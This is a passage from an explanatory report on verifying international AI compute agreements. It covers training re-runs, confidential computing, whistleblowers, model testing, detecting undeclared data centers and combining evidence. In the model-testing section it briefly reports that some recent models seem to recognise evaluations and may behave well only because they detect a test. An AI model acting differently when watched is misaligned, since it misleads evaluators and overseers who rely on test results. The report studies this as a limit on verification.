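Cankaya distinguishes three kinds of failure. If the developer can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the check outright. If the data match but the re-run gives a different result, the declaration may be false or the equipment may have malfunctioned, so someone has to investigate. If the computers doing the check get different results from one another, they release no result, and someone has to investigate why.

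The time needed to check a run depends heavily on how often the developer saves checkpoints. Suppose a run uses 40,000 H100s for 90 days, or 3.6 million chip-days, and 5% of its segments are false. As with the chip inventory, 59 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. If the run has 1,000 segments, each takes 3,600 chip-days, and a trusted group of 1,000 H100s would need about seven months to repeat 59 of them. If it has 100,000 segments, the same group would need about two days, but the developer would have to store a hundred times as many checkpoints.

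A re-run may also differ slightly from the original even when the developer is honest, because AI chips introduce small random variations and different chip models can give different results. The verifying body would have to control these variations or decide in advance how much difference to accept. Baker and colleagues cite training experiments in which the random variation was small compared with the signs of a false declaration.

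A match shows that the declared work leads to the declared result, a property called faithfulness. The verifying body also needs evidence of uniqueness, meaning that nobody could practically have produced the record without doing the work. For this it could check that the starting weights and the order of the training data were random, and that the model has memorized its most recent training data. Researchers have tested these checks in only a few experiments. Even a perfect match doesn't show whether the same chips also did other work, so inspectors would still need the power measurements.

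Parts of the procedure exist as prototypes. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents software that signs and hashes a record of a training job. An outsider can use this record to detect later changes to the model or its files. So far the software handles only fairly simple models for tables and images. Cankaya describes the complete procedure for a model answering a question. Training would be harder to monitor, because the taps would have to surround the entire group of chips or copy some of its fastest internal traffic.

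### Getting an answer without seeing the model

A developer might refuse to load its most valuable model into computers that a foreign inspector trusts. Harack and colleagues call the underlying problem the transparency-security trade-off, in which the openness a state needs to prove compliance may also make it less secure. Because their methods have to work even for military and intelligence computing, they look for a way to check a computation while keeping its contents secret.

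Under one proposal, narrow-purpose devices in each data center's network would hash all the traffic, and the parties would jointly build, maintain and guard a neutral data center. A state would send the neutral data center the encrypted data behind the hashes, and computers there would check whether the work had followed the rules. The other side could add secret tests, but only the results would leave the data center. If the rule were a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, for example, the result could be a yes or no, and the other side would learn nothing about the model's design or training data.

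The devices would have a narrow purpose so that both sides could trust them. Rivals could inspect a simple device or make it together in an older chip factory, whereas examining the full structure of an advanced chip destroys it. Harack and colleagues think such devices could be ready after as little as several months of concentrated work, though they leave open how much installing them everywhere would cost.

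Cankaya is more sceptical about building electronics that two hostile states would both trust. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades and, in Cankaya's account, succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The alternative is for the developer, the verifying body and a third party to each supply their own group of computers. All three groups would receive the same data, and an answer would leave the room only if the groups agreed on it. Both sides would then need to inspect only simple parts such as optical splitters, which are fused glass fibres.

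Both designs reduce what a state has to reveal, but neither removes the trade-off. Cankaya's version may be easier for governments to accept because the plaintext never leaves the developer's site. Harack and colleagues' neutral data center could serve many sites, but the parties would have to agree on where to put it, and each would consider what might happen to the data center if another left the agreement.

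They would also have to decide who or what does the checking inside. Software with fixed rules reveals very little but can't pursue an unexpected finding. Human auditors can, but they learn secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might eventually be able to pursue such findings and still reveal little, since someone could erase their memory afterwards, but it is unclear when they will be reliable enough.

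### Security features inside the chips

Some recent chips have a feature called confidential computing, which offers similar secrecy without a special building. As the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes it, a developer and an evaluator first agree on a program that both can read. The developer supplies its model and the evaluator supplies its test questions, both encrypted. The chip runs the program, and each side learns only the final result. A digital signature confirms that the result came from the agreed program.

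The same features could provide a history of a chip's work. A chip with secure boot, which lets it start only with approved system software, could sign a certificate for each job, identifying the code and data used to produce a model. In principle, this is the most precise of the six approaches, because the evidence comes from inside the chip rather than being inferred from power use or network traffic.

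Chips could also help confirm their own location by answering signals from servers around the world. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within about 200 kilometres of the server. This method would reveal only a general location, and Scher and Thiergart note that it depends on keeping the chip's digital key secret.

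The UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, to run safety tests without exposing confidential material. Parties that broadly trust the chip maker can therefore use it today. Rival states have less reason to rely on it, because the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that the confidentiality is unlikely to hold against all of a state's capabilities. Supporting that warning, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions of this and related technology.

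Baker and colleagues think current chips are unlikely to be secure enough, and note that manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip is made. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful because the feature is already on some leading chips and could spread quickly. But they also list its resistance to very sophisticated attacks as a research priority, so the two groups differ mainly on whether to start before that research is finished.

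### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Large AI projects involve many people who might know about a violation. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others, such as the people who build and maintain the data centers.

A whistleblower programme would give employees a safe way to report what they know. Baker and colleagues suggest letting staff confidentially read some of their employer's declarations so they can recognise false ones. Staff would also meet the verifying body regularly and in person, which would make it harder for an employer or government to silence them. Anonymous reporting and financial rewards could also encourage staff to come forward. The programme would accept reports only on an agreed list of subjects, to protect other secrets.

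The value of the programme depends on how many people know about a violation. If each of GPT-4's 287 contributors independently had a 1% chance of reporting one, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. The real chances are not independent, because a threat that silences one employee may silence them all. Automating research would also reduce the number of people who know about a violation, although people would probably still run the organisations and maintain the buildings.

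Employees may unintentionally reveal something in interviews. Inspectors can ask several of them about the same training run and look for answers that conflict with one another or with the declaration. The questions would have to stay within agreed limits, and the result depends on how well people can lie. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

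National intelligence agencies can collect evidence without the other side's consent, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. But a verifying body that receives such evidence is relying on a state instead of its own measurements. That state has its own interests and may refuse to explain how it obtained the information. Baker and colleagues advise against letting an international agency do its own spying, because this would expose the parties to a new intelligence risk.

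Researchers disagree about how much to rely on evidence from people. Baker and colleagues consider each of the three a full approach that could in principle address every type of claim, but they say the effectiveness of all three is unclear. Harack and colleagues would not make an agreement depend on these three alone. An engineer's report could still be decisive if inspectors learned from it which building to visit or which segment of a training run to repeat.

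### Testing the model itself

Some commitments concern what a model can do or how it behaves. Chip counts can't test those, so the verifying body has to run the model. Scher and Thiergart identify three requirements: the body must have the right model, the test must protect both sides' secrets, and the test must measure what it is supposed to measure. Hashes can help with the first and confidential computing with the second. The third is a scientific problem, and they say the science of evaluating AI models is still in its early stages.

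A chip count is stronger evidence than a model test because a second team can repeat the count, whereas a test only samples the model's behaviour under particular conditions. If a model refuses all of 299 randomly chosen dangerous requests, the arithmetic used for the chip inventory gives 95% confidence that it would comply with fewer than 1% of such requests, but only if it behaves the same way in ordinary use.

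That assumption is becoming harder to defend, because some recent models show signs of recognising when someone is evaluating them. Such a model might behave well because it recognises the test, so a good result is weaker evidence of how it would behave in ordinary use.

Test results are more reliable when they show that a model has a dangerous ability than when they suggest it doesn't. If a model shows testers how to carry out a dangerous task and experts confirm that the method works, the model has that ability. If the model fails, the testers may have asked the wrong questions or given it too little time. A test can therefore show that a developer broke a promise not to release a model with a certain ability, but it can't show with the same confidence that the developer kept it.

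Even a perfectly verified score below an agreed limit would not show that the limit makes anyone safer, as Baker and colleagues point out. A verifying body should therefore report what it tested and under what conditions, and leave the claim that a model is "safe" to people who can defend the choice of test.

### How soon the methods could be ready

Experts disagree widely about the hardware methods. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that optimists expect mechanisms useful for verification between states to reach production at scale in two years, for tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think this is impossible. They may disagree partly because they have different opponents in mind, since a device good enough to check a company may not withstand a major intelligence agency.

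Other estimates fall within this range. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a plan in which two countries would move their chips to licensed data centers, and estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years. Its author has recommended grants to organisations developing this technology, so the forecast is not disinterested. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they had studied needed years of research before they could be used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still places cryptographic proof of training in the research stage. It found no prototype of a system that would require several parties to approve a training run.

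Work in 2026, including Amodo Design's bandwidth limiter and the experiments with electric current, has made some components more concrete. Amodo has also begun testing memory wipes, in which a verifier fills a computer's memory with random data and then asks for samples of it. Fast, correct answers would show that the memory had no room for anything else. These are early tests of single components, and a complete system would also have to withstand attempts by independent experts to break it.

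A survey by Baker and colleagues found that research money was scarce, with $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of tamper-resistant monitoring devices and an expected $2 million to $10 million more for hardware mechanisms in 2025. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that industry and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly lead a consortium to build and deploy prototypes. The consortium would set up test hardware that companies, government agencies and non-profits could use, and offer prizes funded by philanthropists.

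## Searching for facilities that nobody declared

Meters, network taps and re-runs can monitor chips only in buildings that inspectors know about. To support the claim that a declaration is complete, the verifying body has to search everywhere else and find nothing.

How much an empty search tells the other parties depends on how likely it was to find a hidden site if one existed. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a country has one. If the search would find such a site nine times out of ten, an empty result lowers their estimate to about 2%. If it would find the site only three times out of ten, their estimate falls only to about 15%. A verifying body that reports finding nothing should therefore also report how often its methods detect known sites of the size it was searching for.

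*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites an IAEA target of roughly 90% for the probability of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. Inspectors can calculate this probability for declared material because they know how many items were declared and how many they sampled. The paper assumes the same rate for undeclared enrichment plants. Nobody can test that assumption directly, because there is no list of the plants that inspectors missed.

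### Three sub-problems

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that wherever there are enough chips to violate an agreement, those chips must be under control. They divide the work into three sub-problems and examine how each changes as the compute needed for a violation falls.

| Sub-problem | What success means | Last resort | Effect of a lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing escape from the control regime | No monitored facility breaks the agreement | Cut the power to the whole facility | Costs rise, because more facilities need monitoring |
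| Preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition | Every new chip that matters goes to a monitored facility | Halt chip production | Stealing enough chips in transit becomes easier, and secret chip factories may eventually become possible |
| Detecting hidden capacity | No facility above the threshold remains unknown | None | Physical signs fade and the number of possible buildings grows |

Researchers who compared eight proposals for AI agreements conclude that detecting hidden capacity is the sub-problem most likely to become intractable. They found that the proposals focus mostly on chips that are already under control, and that two of the eight include no measure for finding hidden facilities.

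If the parties track every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, no new chips can reach a hidden site, so the verifying body has to search only for chips that existed when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this tracking to work because so few companies make the essential parts. ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Scher and Thiergart consider tracking chips more reliable than searching for secret data centers.

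The argument is less convincing for China, where domestic chips made up about a third of the compute in ChinaTalk's central estimate. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility and leave open how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home. If either government misreported its factories' output, new chips could keep reaching hidden sites, and the verifying body would have to keep searching for as long as the agreement lasted.

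### What facilities of each size reveal

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) write in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that a site with 100,000 H100s needs about 150 megawatts. A site of this size needs power and cooling equipment that analysts can usually see from above. Deliberate concealment makes it harder to find, but Teague and colleagues suggest that even a well-hidden site may be visible to satellites during construction and maintenance.

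A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs less power, about 10 megawatts at Koopmanschap and Barten's round figure of one kilowatt per chip. Its cooling system is still distinctive, because a site of this size normally uses cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so an array of towers beside a small building is unusual.

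Most of that advantage disappears at 1,000 H100-equivalents. A one-megawatt site can use air-cooled chillers, long boxes that sit on the roof or beside the building. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have the same equipment.

A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container and draws about 100 kilowatts. Its cooling units look like the ordinary air conditioners that 43% of American commercial buildings have. Drones and aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but they show the same unremarkable exterior, and a government can refuse to let them fly over.

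Whether these limits matter depends on the commitment. The next table uses the earlier conversion of 29,000 H100 chip-days for 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Visible sign | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 to 150 MW | Extensive cooling and power equipment | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 3 days | 290 days |
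| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | None that stands out | 290 days | 80 years |

A single site too small to recognise from above would need years to exceed a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but a site with 1,000 chips could exceed a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> within a month. A government that wants the stricter cap therefore cannot rely on satellites to find violators.

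### The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit

Koopmanschap and Barten's claim that satellite surveillance is reliable above 10 megawatts comes from a single open test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a program that classifies buildings as data centers or something else. It recognised every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which were 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

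Four sites are very few, since a program that recognised half of all small data centers would still miss all four about one time in sixteen. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so it doesn't show how well the program works at 5 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that the test doesn't establish the smallest size anyone could detect. With more effort, researchers might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may already be able to.

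The perfect score above 10 megawatts should also be treated with caution, because a program that misses one large data center in seven would still have about a 5% chance of finding all of them in a test of 20. The result is also a poor guide to sites whose owners try to hide them, since one of the four sites the program missed was just a small university cluster.

The verifying body could run a better test fairly cheaply. It could take several hundred data centers whose size it knows from permits or declarations, mix them with similar buildings, and ask analysts who have not seen the list to pick out the data centers. The results would give detection rates for each size and country, which are needed to interpret a search that finds nothing. These rates would be too high for deliberately hidden sites, unless some parties agreed to disguise a few buildings for the test.

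### How many places there are to search

In 2023 Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, with 70% confidence. They warned that this was probably an undercount, because their data lacked many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves. They estimated that there were 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts. They did not estimate the number above 1 megawatt, which must fall between the other two.

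Newer counts are higher but use different definitions. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* counted 1,360 large data centers belonging to the biggest cloud and internet companies at the end of 2025. These companies have only 48% of the world's data center capacity, so if most of their large data centers exceed 10 megawatts, Pilz and Heim's range is already out of date. Another 32% of capacity is on the premises of businesses that run their own computers, where a verifying body would have fewer public announcements to work from.

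The number is also growing quickly. In July 2026, Synergy Research Group's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026) listed almost 1,500 more large data centers in the worldwide pipeline. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) found 84 new proposals for sites above 100 megawatts in the first half of 2026.

Commercial directories include smaller sites but have obvious gaps. *Which Countries Have The Most Data Centers?* (Fleck, 2026) reports that the directory Cloudscene lists more than 11,700 operating data centers, including 5,427 in the United States but only 449 in China. The Chinese count is lower than Britain's, which suggests that Cloudscene misses many Chinese sites. Directories also don't always give a site's size. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) used a purchased list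 of 675 large American data centers but found power figures for only 397 of them.

Few of these buildings are full of AI chips, and the public has known about only some of those that are. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used public data to list more than 500 AI systems and estimated that they made up only 10% to 20% of existing capacity. Epoch AI's data center list now covers an estimated 46% of AI compute, but Epoch AI warns that many sites below 100 megawatts "could add up to significant levels of AI compute" (quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*).

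Inspectors could visit every large data center in the world but not every small one. If 50 teams each visited three sites a week, they would need about two months to cover 1,325 sites and almost four years to cover 30,000. Even then, they would have visited only buildings already labelled as data centers, and a hidden site probably wouldn't be labelled as one.

### A ceiling from untraced chips

The verifying body can also track the supply of chips, because nobody can run a hidden data center without them. If it knows how many chips the factories have made and where most of them went, hidden data centers can contain no more than the rest.

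Koopmanschap and Barten calculate a rough ceiling on the size of any hidden cluster by estimating how many chips would remain unaccounted for. They start from the 4.5 million H100-equivalents with no named corporate owner and think that researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave "on the order of a million".

This ceiling is useful but high, since a million H100s could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about three days and could fill ten sites of 100,000 chips or a hundred sites of 10,000. The ceiling also depends on a guess about how many of the 4.5 million someone could trace. The world's stock has more than doubled since, and if the same share were still missing, the ceiling would now be about 2.5 million.

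A further weakness is that a chip's location may be unknown even when its owner is known. A company could appear in the ownership data with 500,000 chips and keep 20,000 of them in a building it never declared. The ceiling therefore holds only if owners also declare where their chips are and inspectors check a sample.

Smuggling estimates also indicate the scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reporting cover nearly 300,000 of these. The range includes Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of one million, but this is weak corroboration because both figures rely on Epoch AI's work. A smuggled chip isn't necessarily part of a secret project, since the buyer may just want to offer ordinary commercial services.

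### Narrowing the search with power records and informants

Electricity records can reduce the number of places to check. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data center draws nearly the same amount around the clock. An electricity company can easily notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but that doesn't identify an AI site, because smelters, paper mills and chip factories have similar loads. Cryptocurrency mines do too, and the US government has identified 137 of them, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts, or 75 megawatts each on average.

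Analysts can use business records and satellite images to narrow down a list of large electricity customers. Suppose a country's electricity companies list 600 customers that draw more than 10 megawatts day and night. Business records identify 500 of them as factories, hospitals and declared data centers. Satellite images show furnaces or timber yards at 80 of the others, which leaves 20 for inspectors to visit. The method requires the electricity companies' cooperation, and it covers only electricity from the grid. It would also fail for a site of 100 kilowatts, because the United States alone has millions of commercial customers of roughly that size.

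Baker and colleagues point out that data centers need many specialised components besides AI chips, so suppliers' public statements or private records could also reveal hidden sites. In the invented case, where 20,000 H100s arrived in a town with no declared data center, analysts could check whether anyone had also delivered large chillers there. If so, the chips are probably running nearby. Otherwise, the importer may really have resold them.

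Informants can help find a facility in an ordinary-looking building, although a small site employs fewer people who could report it. Once a tip identifies a building, nearby sensors can pick up vibration or noise from cooling equipment, even if it is underground. Koopmanschap and Barten consider such sensors a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search a country.

These methods are more powerful together. Suppose satellite images have a 60% chance of revealing a particular hidden site, and power records and informants each have a 50% chance. If their failures were unrelated, all three would miss the site only 10% of the time, and the combined 90% chance of detection would match the IAEA's target. But a government that takes great care to hide a building from satellites will probably also choose its staff carefully and control its electricity records, so the real chance of detection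 would be lower.

### Could a large secret project stay hidden?

Optimists argue that a large project has too many suppliers and employees to stay secret. Some evidence comes from companies that try to avoid attention. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes American projects whose owners use obscure holding companies for as long as possible, including a Meta project under the name Wildcat LLC. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, still found more than 500 planned sites. That is encouraging for searches in the United States, but these companies were mostly hiding from competitors and neighbours. A state hiding a site could also keep the paperwork secret.

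Plan A proposes that the United States and China move their chips to licensed data centers. A comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the Plan A team's estimate of how much compute a competent Chinese effort could secretly obtain if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. With 80% confidence, the team thinks such an effort could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. If the world had 50 million H100-equivalents, this would be between 50,000 and 700,000 of them. The team says that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

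Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, add that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centers that countries could declare. They report that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the declared ones. This may be enough under Plan A, because the declared projects would have far more compute, but under a ban those projects would have stopped. People who agree that a country might hide 100,000 chips can therefore still disagree about whether the agreement is safe.

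The sceptics' best argument is that chips and data centers are unreliable signs of AI progress, because better algorithms can produce sudden advances and many separate laboratories contribute to them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes this argument against a proposal for rival states to watch each other's AI projects and sabotage any that come close to superintelligence. Its main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised American officials in January 2025 and had cost much less to develop than leading American models.

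The DeepSeek episode shows that outsiders can know about a developer and still misjudge what it can do with its hardware. It does not show that a large secret facility can escape detection, because DeepSeek was a known company that released its model openly. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, as estimated, a project that needs 100,000 H100s now would need 10,000 in about two years and 1,000 in about four. In that time, its site would go from being difficult to hide to being indistinguishable from a hospital in satellite images.

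Training across several sites makes this worse. Scher and Thiergart expect that if an agreement prohibited large runs, violators would try to spread them over many data centers, perhaps with about 5,000 chips each. But every additional site creates another chance of discovery. If each of 20 sites had a 10% chance of exposure during the project, inspectors would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. That discovery could then lead them to the others through shared suppliers or staff.

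The evidence supports optimism about finding the largest sites today. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they do not rule out hidden facilities of between 10,000 and 100,000 if a state actively conceals them, and they say that research on active concealment is thin. An agreement that depends on finding every site of 10,000 chips would therefore rely on an ability nobody has demonstrated, and one that starts late would require finding even smaller sites.

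Finding a building may also not be enough. In a discussion of *An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians*, one commenter objects that a state could classify a site and keep inspectors out. Another replies that the parties could track chips so that no classified site received enough of them to matter, or punish a government that refused access. Tracking would work only for chips made after it began, so the verifying body would have no count of the older chips in a building it could not enter.

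## Weighing the sources together

Analysts who can't enter a building may still have a permit, a satellite image and a tip from a former employee, and they have to decide how much each should change their view of a declaration. IAEA staff face the same problem. Barletta, Zarimpas and Zarucki (2016) contrast the well-structured accounts that states submit with open sources, which come in many languages and vary widely in reliability.

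### How to compare unlike evidence

Analysts first convert all the evidence into the same unit and give each figure a margin of error. Suppose an operator declares 40,000 H100s. Analysts estimate 52,000 from the cooling equipment, with a likely range of 37,000 to 73,000, and 46,000 from the electricity company's meter, give or take 5%. The declaration is consistent with the cooling estimate but too low for the meter estimate. Finding out what else draws power from the metered line might explain the discrepancy, whereas a sharper picture of the chillers would not.

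They then ask what they would expect to see if the declaration were false. Statisticians express the answer as a ratio:

strength of evidence = chance of seeing it if the declaration is false ÷ chance of seeing it if the declaration is true

Suppose the site has far more chillers than its declared chips need. If 90% of operators hiding a second hall would have that many, and 30% of honest operators would too because they buy spares, the likelihood ratio is 3, which is modest evidence that the declaration is false. A newspaper article that repeats the operator's figure has a likelihood ratio of 1, because the newspaper would print the figure whether or not it was true.

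Verifiers also have to trace each figure back to the person who measured, planned or invented it, because copying is common in reporting on data centers. When Crusoe (2025) announced an expansion of its site in Abilene, Texas, the trade press printed whole sentences from the press release. insideHPC's *Crusoe Expands AI Data Center Campus in Abilene to 1.2 GW* (2025) did this, so it and the press release count as one source.

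Whether a source is independent also depends on what analysts compare it with. The Federation of American Scientists describes satellite images as an additional layer of independent information about data centers. That is true when analysts compare the images with a list compiled from company announcements, but less true when they compare them with Epoch AI's data, which Epoch AI produced using satellite images.

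### Six estimates for one building

For example, Epoch AI compared six estimates of the total power capacity of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, which ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts. Some were direct reports of power capacity, and others came from its models of cooling equipment and chips. Epoch AI settled on 147 megawatts as the most trustworthy and consistent estimate. Its database now lists 288 megawatts for the first two buildings, or 144 each.

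The close agreement of these six estimates is strong confirmation only if they are independent, and the public evidence shows how such figures can be related. Crusoe, which builds the site, has published its planned power and number of chips. Oracle, which owns the chips, has told investors how much capacity it has delivered. *Abilene Data Center Development*, by the construction company Mortenson, describes the site's two substations. The table converts their figures into megawatts per building, assuming that a building needs 1.4 times as much power as its computing equipment and that each chip, with its share of the server and network, uses 2.1 kilowatts.

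| Published figure | Source | Computing equipment | Whole building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 206 MW for the first two buildings | Crusoe | 103 MW | 144 MW |
| 50,000 chips in each building | Crusoe | 105 MW | 147 MW |
| 1.2 GW for all eight buildings | Crusoe | 107 MW | 150 MW |
| 618 MW for six buildings | Oracle | 103 MW | 144 MW |
| Substations of 200 MW and 1 GW | Mortenson | 107 MW | 150 MW |

The first three rows all come from Crusoe's design. If Crusoe had exaggerated its plans, all three figures could be too high and still agree.

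Oracle's figure of 618 megawatts is probably not independent of Crusoe's. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* notes that it is exactly six times the 103 megawatts Crusoe had reported for each building. This suggests that Oracle multiplied the same design figure, since meter readings from six buildings would be unlikely to come out so evenly. Oracle's statement is better evidence of progress, because it established in September 2026 that six of the eight buildings had been handed over to the customer, which Crusoe's earlier plans could not show.

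The substations are partly independent evidence. Mortenson began the smaller one in May 2022, two years before Crusoe broke ground, so Crusoe's building design probably did not determine its size. The larger one came later and was meant for the growing campus. Satellite images confirm that both exist, but a substation's capacity is only an upper limit on what the buildings can draw from the grid.

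The cooling equipment is the best check on Crusoe's announcement, because Epoch AI can count the installed chillers. If Crusoe had built half of what it announced, there would probably be fewer of them. However, the cooling and chip models both assume the same ratio to get from the computing equipment to the whole building. If the true ratio at Abilene were 1.3 instead of 1.4, both estimates would be about 8% too high.

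Some figures should be left out, such as the capacity of the gas plant at the site. ENR reports that the project added the 340-megawatt plant because the first substation could not supply enough power, while Crusoe describes the turbines as part of the backup supply. Dividing 340 megawatts by two buildings gives 170 megawatts each, and dividing it by eight gives about 43. The plant's capacity is therefore little help in estimating any one building's power until analysts know which buildings it serves.

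On a generous count, then, the evidence has three origins: Crusoe's design, the substations and the equipment visible from above. A standard formula gives the number of independent estimates that *n* related ones are worth, if all are equally accurate:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

*r* is the correlation between their errors, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. Six estimates are worth three independent estimates if *r* is 0.2, and only 1.7 if it is 0.5. At 0.5, even a thousand estimates would be worth less than two independent ones. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured *r* for Abilene, but they show why one new kind of measurement can be more useful than many more reports of the same kind.

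### Two disagreements at Abilene

The same evidence can resolve a dispute about the number of chips. A July 2024 release on Business Wire said each building would hold up to 100,000 GPUs. Crusoe later put the number at 50,000 "GB200 NVL72s" per building. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* took these to be two-chip units and reported 800,000 chips for the whole site. That total seems to match the 2024 release, but both figures depend on Crusoe's wording.

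Power is a better test. At 2.1 kilowatts each, 800,000 chips would need about 1.7 gigawatts for the computing equipment alone, well above the site's total of 1.2 gigawatts. Each building can therefore hold about 50,000 of these chips, as Epoch AI assumes. The 2024 release may have referred to a chip that uses less power.

The other disagreement was about timing. A filing on the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) gave 21 March 2026 as the completion date for Building 3. The building looked complete in an image from 24 March, and Epoch AI estimated that it began operating around 1 April. On 22 April Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational, which implied that only the first two buildings were running. Epoch AI then moved its estimated start date for Building 3 to late May, according to its *Changelog*.

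The filing and the image agreed, but neither was good evidence that the computers were running. The filing was a forecast from February 2025, and a finished building looks much the same from outside whether or not its computers are on. The only hint that they might not be running was that fewer cars were parked beside Buildings 3 and 4 than beside the two working buildings.

### What independence is worth

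Related errors also reduce the chance of catching a violation. Suppose three methods have a 50%, 40% and 30% chance of detecting a violation. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21%, so together they detect it 79% of the time. If the two weaker methods catch only violations that the strongest would have caught anyway, the combined chance stays at 50%.

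Analysts can also do better than 79% by choosing methods that miss different violations. The three percentages add up to more than 100, so in principle the methods could together catch every violation. Satellites miss small sites, grid records miss sites with their own generators, and informants are scarce in projects with few staff. A violator would need a small, off-grid site with few employees to avoid all three.

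The way inspectors choose sites can make their findings depend on another source without anyone noticing. If they visited only buildings that looked suspicious in satellite images, they could confirm or dismiss those suspicions but would never find a site that the images had missed. The verifying body should therefore choose some sites at random or using other evidence.

Baker and colleagues call their six approaches to AI verification "largely independent" and treat satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements. But the six share some weaknesses. Network taps and power sensors may both need a trusted group of computers to analyse the results, so someone who tampered with those computers could defeat both. A verifying body that claims two methods are independent should be able to explain why no single fault, bribe or order could disable both.

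### Why one alarm proves little

A test that catches most violators can still flag mostly innocent sites. Suppose one of 1,000 sites is violating an agreement, and a test flags 90% of violators and 5% of innocent sites. On average it will flag 0.9 violators and about 50 innocent sites, so a flagged site has only about a 2% chance of being guilty. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the following results if analysts add further tests that are equally accurate and independent. These figures are illustrative and don't come from any real test.

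| Tests that flag the same site | Violators flagged, on average | Innocent sites flagged, on average | Chance that a flagged site is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.90 | 50 | 2% |
| Two out of two | 0.81 | 2.5 | 24% |
| Three out of three | 0.73 | 0.12 | 85% |

Each flag multiplies the odds of guilt by 18 (90% divided by 5%). The odds start at 1 to 999, so they rise to 18 to 999 after one flag, 324 to 999 after two, and 5,832 to 999 after three.

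The improvement depends on the tests making different mistakes. If the second test also flags half of the innocent sites that the first one flagged, a site flagged by both has only a 3% chance of being guilty. This could easily happen when looking for AI data centers. A cryptocurrency mine has heavy cooling equipment and a steady electrical load, so an image test and a power test might both flag it for the same innocent reason.

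Requiring three flags would also miss the 27% of violators who escape at least one of the tests. Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues describe a similar tradeoff in nuclear inspection in *IAEA Safeguards*. The IAEA wanted the probability of detection as high as possible and that of a false alarm as low as possible, but with a given instrument, inspectors usually improve one by making the other worse. A verifying body can ease the problem by using a cheap test on every site, then a different, more precise test on the 51 or so sites that the first one flags.

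Governments may also start with different levels of suspicion. After a single flag, a government that initially gave each of its rival's sites a 10% chance of being in violation would put the chance at 67% for the flagged site, while the analysts in the example would put it at 2%. Both estimates are correct given their starting assumptions. After three independent flags, they rise to 99.8% and 85%, so strong independent evidence can bring suspicious and trusting governments closer together.

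### Iraq: many reports, few sources

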